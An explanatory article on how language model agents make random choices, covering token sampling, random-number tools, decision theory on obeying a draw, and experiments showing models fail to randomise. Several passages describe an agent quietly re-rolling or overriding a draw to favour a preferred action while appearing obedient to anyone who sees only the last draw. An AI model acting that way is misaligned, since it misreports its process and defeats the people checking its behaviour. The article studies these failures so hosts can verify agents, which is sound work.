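# Random-number tools for language model agents: whether agents follow the draw, and how others can check it

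## How an agent can make a random choice

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model, such as Claude or GPT, to carry out tasks like searching files, sending messages or spending money, often without a person approving each step. Some tasks require a random choice. Tax authorities audit at random so that evaders cannot work out who is safe, and shops vary the timing of their sales so that rivals cannot anticipate them. Foster (2026) points out in *Do Language Models Mix?* that people increasingly delegate such strategic decisions to agents. To make a random choice, an agent can rely on the randomness that already goes into its text, or it can call a random-number tool, a function that returns a random number on request.

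In game theory, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action and leaves the pick to chance. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) give the example of a security agent that can inspect one of four servers, A to D, while an attacker who has watched its habits attacks one of them. Inspecting the attacked server blocks the attack. If the agent always inspects A, the attacker can attack B and win every time. If the agent inspects each server with probability 1/4, an attack on any server succeeds with probability 3/4, and the agent cannot do better with one inspection. In general, the attacker picks the server with the smallest inspection probability p and succeeds with probability 1 − p. Inspecting one server more than 1/4 of the time means inspecting another less than 1/4 of the time, which raises the attacker's chance of success.

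### Tokens, temperature and tool calls

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run. The software that runs the model then picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called token sampling. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

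Hydari and Iqbal illustrate one such pick with made-up numbers. A customer-service model has four candidate tokens (look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request), with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software lays these end to end along the line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it. A 0.40 gives "look up the order" and a 0.70 gives "escalate the case". *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) accordingly treats sampling as a deterministic function of the probabilities and a random number, with all the chance coming from the random number.

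Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the pick. With scores z and temperature T, token i gets probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. At T = 0.5 the leading token in the toy example rises from 0.637 to 0.869, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.453. Temperature zero conventionally means that the software always takes the likeliest token, so a model that gives "Heads" 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49 would return heads on every toss. No positive temperature changes the order of the tokens. A developer can flatten a lopsided distribution this way, but cannot in general turn it into the particular one that the task requires.

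To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a loop. The host, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the prompts, runs the tools and carries out the actions. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output that names a function and its inputs. The model cannot run the function itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model outputs the request, the host runs the code and sends back the result in its next message, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for another reason. (For some tools, such as code execution, Anthropic's servers run the code.) A random number from a tool therefore reaches the model as a few more characters of input. It can influence the tokens the model outputs next, but no mechanism forces those tokens to follow it.

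### The five steps of a random choice

Whatever the source of chance, the agent and its host have to get through the same steps:

1. Choose the probabilities of the actions.
2. Obtain a draw, which is one value from a random source.
3. Apply the mapping rule, which turns the draw into an action.
4. Carry out the action.
5. Record the probabilities, the rule, the draw and the action.

Suppose action A should have probability 1/3 and action B probability 2/3. A suitable mapping rule is "choose A if the number is below 1/3, otherwise choose B". Under this rule, the agent chooses A if the tool returns 0.27 and B if it returns 0.58.

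For equally likely options, the usual rule is to multiply the draw by the number of options, round down, and count along the list from zero. Gu and colleagues reproduce a response in which Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, does this with seven colours and a draw of 0.6394. The product is about 4.48, which rounds down to 4, the position of purple in the list. With the four servers and a draw of 0.27, the same arithmetic gives 1, which is server B.

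The agent has to choose its rule before the draw. "Choose A if the number is below 1/3" and "choose A if the number is 2/3 or more" both give A a probability of 1/3, but a draw of 0.27 leads to A under the first rule and B under the second. An agent that sees the draw before choosing a rule can therefore take either action and still show a rule with the right probabilities.

Choosing probabilities and acting on them are different skills, and Foster tests them separately. In one task, the model plays a game against an opponent and has to work out the probabilities itself. In the other, the prompt states the probabilities and the model only has to make choices that match them. A better random-number generator won't help an agent that inspects server A nine times in ten because it misjudged the attacker.

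### Where the random numbers come from

Most random numbers in computing are pseudorandom. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic algorithm that starts from a value called the seed and computes a long sequence that behaves, for practical purposes, like a series of random draws. The same seed gives the same sequence, which lets a developer replay a run. But if the host restarts the generator with the same seed for every decision, every decision gets the same number. Gu and colleagues saw this happen when Gemini models wrote and ran code to make their draws, and they suspect that the environment running the code used a fixed seed. Seeding from the clock helps, though copies of an agent that start at almost the same moment can still get related draws. A fresh draw is independent of every earlier draw and of the draws of other copies. How much this independence matters depends on who is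 trying to predict the agent.

Hardware sources measure a physical process, such as electrical noise in a circuit, so they have no seed to repeat. Operating systems commonly feed these measurements into a cryptographic generator, whose output an outsider cannot feasibly predict without knowing its internal state. A random-number tool can get this protection by using the operating system's generator, which takes a line or two of code. There is little reason to build the tool any other way unless the developer needs to reproduce earlier draws.

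Token sampling typically uses a pseudorandom generator too, so the tool's number isn't necessarily more random than the one used to pick a token. The two methods differ in how the number leads to an action.

### Why a random token is not a random action

An action usually spans several tokens. "Move left" and "move right" share their first token, as Gu and colleagues note, so sampling that token doesn't decide between them. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for agents that improve themselves, describes the general structure, in which the model generates a sequence of tokens and a deterministic parser extracts the action from it. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. The probability of action A is the sum of these products over every sequence from which the parser extracts A, including "A", "Server A" and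 "I will inspect A". For A to have probability 1/3, this sum has to equal 1/3, and no setting controls the sum directly.

Reasoning widens the gap. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose the reasoning favours server C in 95 runs out of 100, and the token "C" then has probability 0.999. The software still samples the last token, but the choice was effectively made several hundred tokens earlier, and the agent inspects C about 95% of the time. Gu and colleagues avoided measuring token probabilities after a reasoning trace because the trace may already have committed the model to an answer. Foster quotes a reply in which Gemma 4, an open-weight model, works out that it should be flipping a coin, continues "But since I have to pick one", and picks one.

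Token sampling can still change an agent's actions from run to run. Hydari and Iqbal show how one different token can turn a request to look up an order into a request to escalate the case. The agent then receives different information, and the two runs diverge. Agents can vary even at temperature zero, because providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can shift the scores slightly, enough to reverse a near tie between two tokens. But a developer who wants an agent to inspect server A one time in four needs a particular probability, which this kind of variation doesn't guarantee.

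Developers can also no longer set the temperature on some of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave temperature and the related sampling settings out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove temperature whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra.

### Three ways to arrange the steps

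**(a) The model answers directly.** The prompt asks for a choice and the model returns one, say "B". The model sets the probabilities, often without stating them. The software that runs the model draws every token at random, using the token probabilities in place of a mapping rule. The host parses the answer, carries it out and records the text, but the random numbers normally stay inside the software that runs the model. This method needs nothing extra, but experiments have found that models do it badly.

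**(b) The model calls a random-number tool and then chooses.** In Foster's version, the tool returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Under the prompt's rules, the model may draw up to four times per decision and chooses whether and how to use the draws. Its final answer counts as the decision, whatever the tool returned. The host makes the draw, carries out the action and can log both. The model still chooses the probabilities and applies the mapping rule, so it can re-roll (ask for another draw after seeing the first, and act on the later one) or override the draw (take an action other than the one the rule gives).

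An agent may also never call the random-number tool, and a developer cannot always force it to. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, returns an error if the host tries to force a tool call. Anthropic suggests naming the tool in the instructions instead and, if the application depends on the call, adding a system message that the call is required on this turn. The host can also refuse to act on any answer that arrives without a draw.

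**(c) The model states probabilities and the host does the rest.** The model outputs something like "A: 1/3, B: 2/3". The host makes the draw, applies the rule, acts and keeps the record. The model doesn't see the number before the host acts, so it has nothing to re-roll or override at that point. Some evidence suggests that this division of labour suits language models. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to produce one of two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It gave the likelier answer in all 200 calls, yet described the 70/30 split correctly when asked for the distribution.

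Stated probabilities can still be unusable. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested this method on a small model (1.5 billion parameters) with 100 target distributions. For 46 of them, the model's lists contained only zero probabilities, and for another 14 they contained only outcomes outside the permitted set. Larger models should do better, but a host should still check that the probabilities are non-negative, add up to one and refer to permitted outcomes, and should have a fallback for when they don't.

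| Step | (a) Model answers directly | (b) Model calls a tool, then chooses | (c) Host draws and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose probabilities | Model settles on one action | Model settles on one action and skips the tool | Model states wrong or unusable probabilities |
| Obtain a draw | Token probabilities differ from the intended ones | Model re-rolls, or the generator repeats a seed | Generator repeats a seed |
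| Apply the mapping rule | No explicit rule exists | Model misapplies the rule or overrides the draw | Host's code contains an error |
| Carry out the action | Parser misreads the answer | Parser misreads the answer | A later step by the agent undoes the action |
| Record it | Log lacks the random numbers | Log may lack the rule | Log may lack the stated probabilities |

Even when the host makes the draw and acts on it, the agent can undo that action in a later step. If the draw sends the agent to server B, for example, the model can still request an inspection of server A on the next turn. The host's draw protects only a single choice, so the host also has to restrict later actions to keep the agent from reversing it.

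For the four servers, the right probabilities are known in advance, so the host could handle the whole choice without the model. A developer needs the model only when the probabilities depend on something it has to work out, such as which server holds the most valuable data this week. With either the tool or the host draw, outsiders have to trust the host that the number was random.

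## What decision theory says about using and obeying a random device

A random-number tool is useful only if the agent has a reason to act at random, and in standard decision theory it usually has none. An expected-utility maximiser assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose such an agent values option A at 10 and option B at 6. If it picks A with probability p, its expected utility is 10p + 6(1 − p), which is 8 with a fair coin and reaches 10 only if the agent always picks A. If the two options have the same utility, flipping a coin does no harm, but the agent would do equally well by picking either one without it.

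The same holds for plans with many steps. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, point out that a lottery over complete plans is a lottery over the outcomes of those plans, so its value is an average of their values and can't exceed the best of them. Making a new draw at each step doesn't help either, as long as the agent never meets the same decision twice without realising it. John Isbell showed this in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce a proof. The agent passes each decision at most once, so if the rest of its plan is fixed, its expected utility is linear in the probabilities it uses there. It can move all the probability to the best action at that decision without lowering its expected utility, then repeat this at other decisions until no randomness is left.

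Even breaking a tie with a coin can be a mistake for some agents. Doody's *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* considers agents that follow Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such an agent starts from the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose r(x) = x² and the agent must choose between a certain 0.25 and an even chance of 1 or 0. The gamble is worth 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, so the agent is indifferent. If it tosses a coin to decide, it faces a 1/4 chance of 0, a 1/2 chance of 0.25 and a 1/4 chance of 1. That is worth 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75, or about 0.19, so the agent should pick either option without tossing the coin.

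An expected-utility maximiser has a use for randomness in two situations: when an opponent may predict its choices, and when it faces decisions that it can't tell apart.

### Opponents who predict

The calculation with options A and B assumes that A stays worth 10 however often the agent picks it. That assumption fails when an attacker can predict the agent's choice. With the four servers, inspecting A becomes worthless once the attacker expects it, so the agent does best to spread its inspections evenly.

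The timing of the draw doesn't matter here. The agent could draw a year's worth of inspections in January, keep the list secret and follow it day by day. An attacker who never sees the list does no better than against an agent that draws each morning. But the entries have to be independent, because the attacker can watch the inspections and look for a pattern, so a list that repeats every week would protect the agent for about a week.

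### The absent-minded driver

Randomness can also help an agent that has no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein's example is a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. To get home, he must leave the highway at the second exit (payoff 4). The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

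Any fixed rule therefore applies at both intersections. If the rule is to exit, he takes the first exit and gets 0. If the rule is to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. No fixed rule gets him home, because he would have to do different things at two intersections he can't tell apart. If he tosses a fair coin at each intersection, he gets home a quarter of the time, and his expected payoff rises to 1.25.

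He can do a little better with a biased coin. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, the second with probability p(1 − p), and neither with probability p². His expected payoff is

0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. Isbell's argument against randomising fails here because the driver can face the same decision twice. The payoff therefore includes p², which makes it a curve that peaks between p = 0 and p = 1 rather than a straight line.

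All of this depends on a new, independent toss at each intersection, which is how Piccione and Rubinstein define the driver's random device. If he instead tossed once in the bar, wrote "exit" or "continue" on his hand and followed it at both intersections, he would never get home, because that requires continuing at the first and exiting at the second. His expected payoff would be p, the probability that his hand reads "continue".

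| Plan | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh draw at each intersection, p = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| One shared draw, p = 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With a shared draw, the p that was best for fresh draws yields only 2/3. His best plan is then to set p = 1, which yields 1 but means he always continues and no longer randomises.

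Partial independence still has some value. Suppose the second draw repeats the first with probability c and is otherwise independent. The expected payoff from continuing with probability p is then cp + (1 − c)(4p − 3p²). At c = 1/2, the driver should continue with probability 5/6, for an expected payoff of about 1.04. Once c reaches 2/3, he should always continue and ignore the coin. A driver who doesn't know about the repeats and keeps p = 2/3 does worse than one without a coin once c exceeds 1/2. Software can turn independent draws into shared ones without anyone noticing, for instance when it retries a failed step or starts several copies of an agent.

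### When a shared draw is better

Game theorists distinguish two ways of randomizing. A mixed strategy, in the strict sense, picks a complete plan at random once, before anything happens. A behavioural strategy makes a new draw at each decision. The two are equivalent for a single choice, such as which server to inspect today. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that they are also equivalent over many decisions if the agent has perfect recall, meaning that it always remembers what it knew and what it did. For every strategy of one kind, there is then one of the other kind that gives all outcomes the same probabilities. An agent with perfect recall can therefore make its draws in advance and follow a stored list without changing those probabilities.

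Without perfect recall, some problems need a behavioural strategy, as the driver's does, and others need a mixed one. For an example of the second kind, imagine a courier who leaves a package in locker A or locker B in the morning. A colleague has to collect it in the evening without knowing which locker the courier used, and during the day a thief can open one of the two. If the pair toss a coin the day before and both go by the result, the colleague always opens the right locker and the thief guesses right half the time, so the delivery succeeds with probability 1/2. If they each toss their own coin, the colleague opens the right locker only half the time, and the probability of success falls to 1/4. No other pair of separate coins, however biased, does better against a thief who knows the bias.

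Piccione and Rubinstein find in Isbell's paper a reading in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation. Its members have the same interests but act at different moments and can't always tell each other what they have done, so they follow instructions issued in advance. Several copies of one program fit this description well. The copies need fresh draws if they have to spread out, and a shared draw if they have to match without communicating.

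### Whether the driver should follow his own plan

So far the driver has only planned to obey his coin. Suppose he settled on p = 2/3 in the bar and has now reached an intersection. Over many trips he passes the first intersection every time and the second on 2/3 of trips, so 3/5 of the intersections he sees are first ones. If he reconsiders and picks a new p for this intersection and any later one, he can expect

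(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p).

This peaks at p = 1/3. He now wants to exit with probability 2/3, twice as often as he planned, although he has learned nothing he didn't foresee in the bar. The only plan he wouldn't want to change when he reconsiders it this way is to exit with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the 4/3 from his original plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

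Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but find no inconsistency between the two. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves work out one way to remove the conflict, which they developed partly in discussions with Aumann. The driver at an intersection controls only what he does now, and should assume that he will follow the plan if he comes to another. If he exits, he gets 4 with probability 2/5, which is worth 8/5. Continuing gets him 1 if this is the second intersection (probability 2/5). If it is the first (probability 3/5), he can expect 2, because the plan then takes him home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3. Continuing is therefore worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1, which is also 8/5, so he gains nothing by departing from the plan.

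He loses nothing either, at least on this accounting, so this is a weak reason to obey. A better reason is that his two decisions are linked. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* describes them as logically correlated because of the driver's bad memory. If he tosses "exit" and talks himself out of it, he will presumably do the same at the other intersection, since he will have the same thoughts there. A driver who always does this never exits, and gets 1. Piccione and Rubinstein take no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they regard sticking to the best plan made at the bar as obviously the right rule of behaviour. That seems correct, because an argument for changing the plan is a bad one if accepting it always leaves the driver with a lower average payoff.

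### Indifference in equilibrium

The same indifference appears whenever two players randomise against each other in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's plan is a best reply to the other's. If a player gives positive probability to two actions, both must be equally good, or the player would do better to drop the worse one. In the server game, the attacker chooses each server with probability 1/4, so inspecting any server blocks the attack with probability 1/4. If the draw comes up C and the agent inspects A instead, its chance of blocking the attack that day is unchanged.

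The agent starts to lose once the attacker notices that it overrides draws. Suppose it overrides half of the draws that don't come up A and inspects server A instead. It then inspects A with probability 0.625 and each of the other servers with probability 0.125, so an attack on server B succeeds 7 times in 8 instead of 3 times in 4. Equilibrium theory gives the agent no reason to override. The reason to obey lies outside the single choice, in what the attacker can learn about the agent's habits.

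### Commitment, and the temptation to skip

An agent that is indifferent between its options has no incentive to disobey the draw, but an agent that has committed to a random policy that the other side can see often does.

Suppose the agent loses 1 when it inspects and 20 when it misses a violation, while a violation it catches does no damage. The other side gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 from a detected one. If the agent inspects with probability q, the other side's expected payoff from a violation is (1 − q) − 9q = 1 − 10q. The other side therefore complies once q reaches 0.10, assuming it complies when indifferent.

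An agent that inspects every day loses 1 a day, and one that never inspects loses 20. If the agent commits to inspecting 10% of the time and the other side believes it, the agent loses 0.10 a day on average and suffers no violations. If the two sides choose at the same moment and neither can commit, the agent randomises in equilibrium, which it does only if it expects to lose the same amount whether or not it inspects. The other side must therefore violate 5% of the time (20 × 0.05 = 1), and the agent loses 1 a day on average, ten times as much as when it can commit.

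von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove the general result behind this. They compare a game in which both players choose at once with a version in which one player, the leader, first commits to a mixed strategy and the other replies. The leader does at least as well by committing as in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how a computer can find the best commitment efficiently in a two-player game of this kind. For each reply the other side could make, find the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make this reply optimal, then compare the results. Here there are two replies. To get compliance, the agent needs q of at least 0.10, and the cheapest such policy costs 0.10. If it accepts violation, q can be at most 0.10, and the cheapest policy costs 0.10 + 0.90 × 20 = 18.10. The agent should commit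 to 10% and get compliance.

When a draw comes up "inspect", the agent has a reason to ignore it. The agent knows that the other side is complying, because the policy was chosen to make it comply, so an inspection would lose the agent 1 and find nothing. The same reasoning applies to every such draw, and an agent that always accepts it never inspects. Skipping every inspection saves an average of 0.10 a day, so a single undetected violation wipes out the savings of 200 days. Skipping only some of the inspections doesn't help much. If the agent skips half, its real inspection rate is 5%, a violation gains the other side 0.5 on average, and the other side violates every day. The agent then loses an average of 0.05 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.05 a day.

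If the other side could never find out the real rate, skipping would be profitable and consistent with expected-utility theory. The agent's reason to obey is therefore only as strong as the other side's ability to learn what the agent does, whether from experience, records or the agent's instructions.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson describe three kinds of agent that decision theorists distinguish by how each handles a plan it will later want to drop. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment. It adopts the 10% policy, skips the inspections and loses 20 a day once the other side notices. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would skip the inspections and plans accordingly. Unless it can bind itself, the best it can expect is the equilibrium loss of 1. A resolute agent adopts the policy, follows it and loses 0.10. Bradley and Stefánsson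 report that most decision theorists take rationality to require sophistication, even though the resolute agent loses only a tenth as much. The usual solution, which goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955, is for the sophisticated agent to bind itself in advance. It can do this by letting the host make the draw and carry out the result.

### Machina's parent

The inspector values the coin for its effect on someone else's behaviour. People also toss coins because they think it fair, which changes the question of whether to obey the result. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that someone who has to give an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people may strictly prefer a coin toss to giving it to either outright, because the toss gives both a chance. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about who ends up with the good can't have this preference, because if the two outcomes are equally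 good, any lottery between them is just as good.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, turned this into a puzzle about obeying the result. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing. She tosses, and as she is about to hand over the treat, the losing child reminds her that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to the other child outright, and asks for another. Given her stated preferences, she should agree. The same argument applies after every toss, so neither child ever gets the treat.

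Machina's mother refuses because the child has had his chance. Machina defends her by rejecting an assumption called consequentialism, which here means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, as if the rest of the decision tree had never existed. The child's argument needs this assumption because it treats the moment after the toss as a new decision. But the mother doesn't judge each branch of a lottery separately from the others, or she wouldn't have preferred the toss in the first place. She still counts the risk that the loser has already borne, so handing over the treat now completes a fair procedure, even though it would have been unfair to hand it over without a toss.

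In Machina's story, the child asks for a second toss only because he lost. Bradley and Stefánsson calculate that if the mother tosses again for that reason, his total chance of getting the treat becomes 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the other child's falls to 1/4. The second toss undoes the equality that was the reason for the first. Each child would still have an even chance if she always tossed twice and went by the second result.

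Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case, with three people. The decision maker can give a good to the first person outright or toss a coin between the other two, in which case whoever receives it bears a small burden. The decision maker prefers the toss because it is fairer. Once the coin has landed, though, the chances are gone, and giving the good to the first person would avoid the burden. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the decision maker should still obey the coin. On their view, a chance is a benefit in itself, and ignoring the result takes that benefit back from both people who had it. This argument depends on a chance being worth having even for someone who doesn't end up with the good. Someone who rejects that has no reason to obey the coin in this case, and arguably no reason to toss it.

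People do seem to want a second toss. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, thought it most plausible that people judge the procedure before a lottery and the outcome after it. They cited parents' experience with two or more children as anecdotal evidence, but knew of no experiment that had looked directly for the resulting change in preference. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues have since run one. In a typical decision, two equally deserving households share twenty lottery tickets, one of which wins a prize. Household A already holds ten, which it did nothing to earn, and the subject divides the other ten. Giving all ten to household B makes the chances equal. Subjects often chose this fair lottery beforehand, then switched once they knew the result.

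Trautmann and Wakker see two remedies for such reversals. One is resolute choice, as in Machina's defence of the mother. The other is an outside commitment, such as an organisation that holds its members to the procedure they accepted.

### What re-rolling does to the probabilities

The mother's second toss is a re-roll, and the same arithmetic applies to any draw. Suppose an agent prefers an action that should have probability q, and draws again whenever it gets something else, up to n draws in all. It misses its preferred action only if every draw misses, so the action's real probability is

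1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an agent redraws whenever the action it wants doesn't come up, an action that should have probability 0.10 has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 with one retry and 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34 with up to four draws, the number Foster's experiment allows per decision.

| Planned probability of the preferred action | With one retry | With up to four draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
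| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Redrawing to get a preferred action makes the other actions less likely. If an agent draws one of four servers to inspect with equal probability, but prefers server A and allows itself one retry when it draws another, it inspects each of the other three with probability 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. An attack on one of those three then succeeds 81% of the time instead of 75%. If the agent allows itself up to four draws, the attack succeeds 89% of the time.

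Re-rolling is even more effective at avoiding an action. If each draw selects the disliked action with probability q, and the agent redraws whenever that happens, up to n draws in total, it takes the action with probability qⁿ. With one retry, an inspection rate of 10% becomes 1%. The other side then gains by violating, and the agent's expected loss rises from 0.10 to 19.81 a day. The agent still acts on a genuine random number each day and applies its mapping rule correctly, so someone who sees only the last draw can't tell it from an obedient agent.

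Drawing again is harmless if the decision to redraw does not depend on which action the first draw favoured. If the tool fails and returns no number, for example, the agent can call it again. Some mapping rules require repeats. To choose among five options with a six-sided die, an agent can number the options from 1 to 5 and roll again on a six, which gives each option a probability of 1/5. The agent has to adopt that rule before the first roll, keep rolling until a number from 1 to 5 comes up, and then act on that number.

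## Experiments without a tool, with a supplied number and with a code sandbox

An agent without a random-number tool has to get its randomness from token sampling. Gu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how well that works. They then tried helping the model, either by putting a random number in the prompt or by giving it a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code it writes.

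In these experiments, researchers usually send the same prompt hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation, and compare how often each answer comes back with the probabilities in the prompt. They need many runs because a single answer is compatible with almost any distribution. The prompt normally states the probabilities, so the model only has to act on them. It also gives the model no reason to favour one answer, so an agent could pass every test and still override a draw that went against its preference. A working agent also makes decisions partway through long tasks, where the surrounding text may change which answer it favours.

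### Answers without any help

Gu and colleagues ran the four-server problem on three of Google's Gemini models. They prompted each model 1,024 times to choose among the servers with equal probability, so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit its choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C in 70.0% of calls, server B in 29.7%, and A or D in the remaining 0.3%. An attacker who learned this distribution would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a uniform choice. The attacker's success rate would also be 99.9% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash.

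Gu and colleagues calculated the attacker's success rate as one minus the lowest inspection frequency, without running an actual attack. This slightly overstates the rate, because over 1,024 calls some server will be inspected a little less than its equal share by chance. Even a perfect uniform sampler would score about 77%, but the gap between 77% and 99.9% is far too large to be due to chance.

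Gu and colleagues also gave four models simpler requests, for a random digit, a number between 0 and 1, or a value from a normal distribution (the bell curve). They checked the answers with goodness-of-fit tests, which produce a p-value, the probability that a correct sampler would stray at least as far from the target as the model did. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against the sampler. The largest of the twelve p-values was about 2 × 10⁻⁴². The errors were also large; with enough data, even a small error can produce a tiny p-value. In the data Gu and colleagues plotted, Qwen3-8B's two most frequent digits made up 837 of its 1,024 answers, whereas any two digits from a fair sampler would average about 205.

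Some of the models' favourite answers are familiar numbers, such as 7 and 42. Others depend on the order of the options. When the options were left, right, up, down and fire, one model chose "up" 630 times in 1,024. When "up" and "down" were moved to the front of the list, it chose "left" or "right" in all but 30 of its answers. An attacker who knew the prompt could learn these preferences by running the same model.

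In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked for a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, with 100 calls for each value of p. The share of 1s stayed near zero until p reached 0.5 and then jumped to nearly one. If a model had followed the instruction, the share would have risen in a straight line with p. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a 1 in only 2% of calls when the prompt asked for 45%. Seven other models showed the same jump.

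The models behave as if the prompt had asked which answer is more likely. In a test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o always answered A when the targets were 70% for A and 30% for B, and always answered B when the targets were swapped. A model's preference for certain words seems to matter mainly when the targets are equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured "sun" over "moon" when the target for each was 50%, but never chose "sun" when Yang and Zhang lowered its target to 49%.

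In one of Yang and Zhang's tasks, a fragment of RNA matches two genes equally well, and the model has to assign it to one. So far, 1,000 fragments have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B, so choosing A 40% of the time would keep the totals accurate. Five models worked out the 40% correctly, then almost never chose A. Software built on such a model would assign nearly every ambiguous fragment to gene B and overstate that gene's activity. In a business game that also called for a mixed strategy, the models tended to fail earlier, trying to outguess the opponent and often not considering randomising at all.

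Newer models have the same problem. On 1 September 2026, Żatuchin asked six systems for six random numbers between 1 and 49, 200 times each (*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 8 different sets, and 101 of its 200 answers were 7, 14, 22, 31, 38 and 46. The chance of any set repeating in 200 fair draws is about 1 in 700. The most varied system, Grok 4.5, gave 93 different sets. Żatuchin didn't check whether the providers had stored earlier answers and sent them again, which would also produce repeats. That can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Jang and colleagues found similar concentration in open models they ran on their own hardware.

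General ability doesn't seem to help much either. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) set 448 sampling problems and collected 100 answers to each. A model failed a problem if a correct sampler would do as badly less than once in 10,000 tries. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, while Qwen3.5-2B, a far smaller model, passed about 18%. Foster also has models choose without a tool, as a baseline for testing a tool.

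### Temperature, reasoning and memory

Raising the temperature helps only a little. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen3-8B gave its most common digit 591 times in 1,024, when each digit should have come up about 102 times. At 2.0, its two most common digits still came up 352 and 349 times. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, but the answers still failed the tests, and many no longer had the format that the parser needed.

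Jang and colleagues' measurements show why raising the temperature could not make GPT-4o produce a 70/30 split. If the scores of two tokens differ by Δ, the odds between them at temperature T are exp(Δ/T). A 70/30 split therefore requires Δ/T to equal ln(7/3), or about 0.85. When the prompt included an instruction to split 70/30, GPT-4o's scores differed by 14.75, which would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at 17 the thousands of irrelevant tokens in the vocabulary would together be much more likely than the two answers. Without the instruction, the difference was only 6.5, so asking for a 70/30 split had made the odds more lopsided.

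Reasoning doesn't make models sample correctly, but turning it off can make their sampling worse. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100. With reasoning on, models often describe the distribution accurately but then give a number they produce too often. In one case, according to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro got a 3 from a pseudorandom generator, but no generator was running, and the model's final answer was 8.

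Another idea is to show the model its earlier choices so that it can balance them. With this history, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each digit about equally often but rarely chose the same digit twice in a row. Gu and colleagues recorded only 14 repeats in about 1,000 consecutive pairs, whereas random draws would give about 100. A patrol agent with this habit would inspect every server about equally often in the long run, but an attacker could exploit this by choosing the server it had just inspected.

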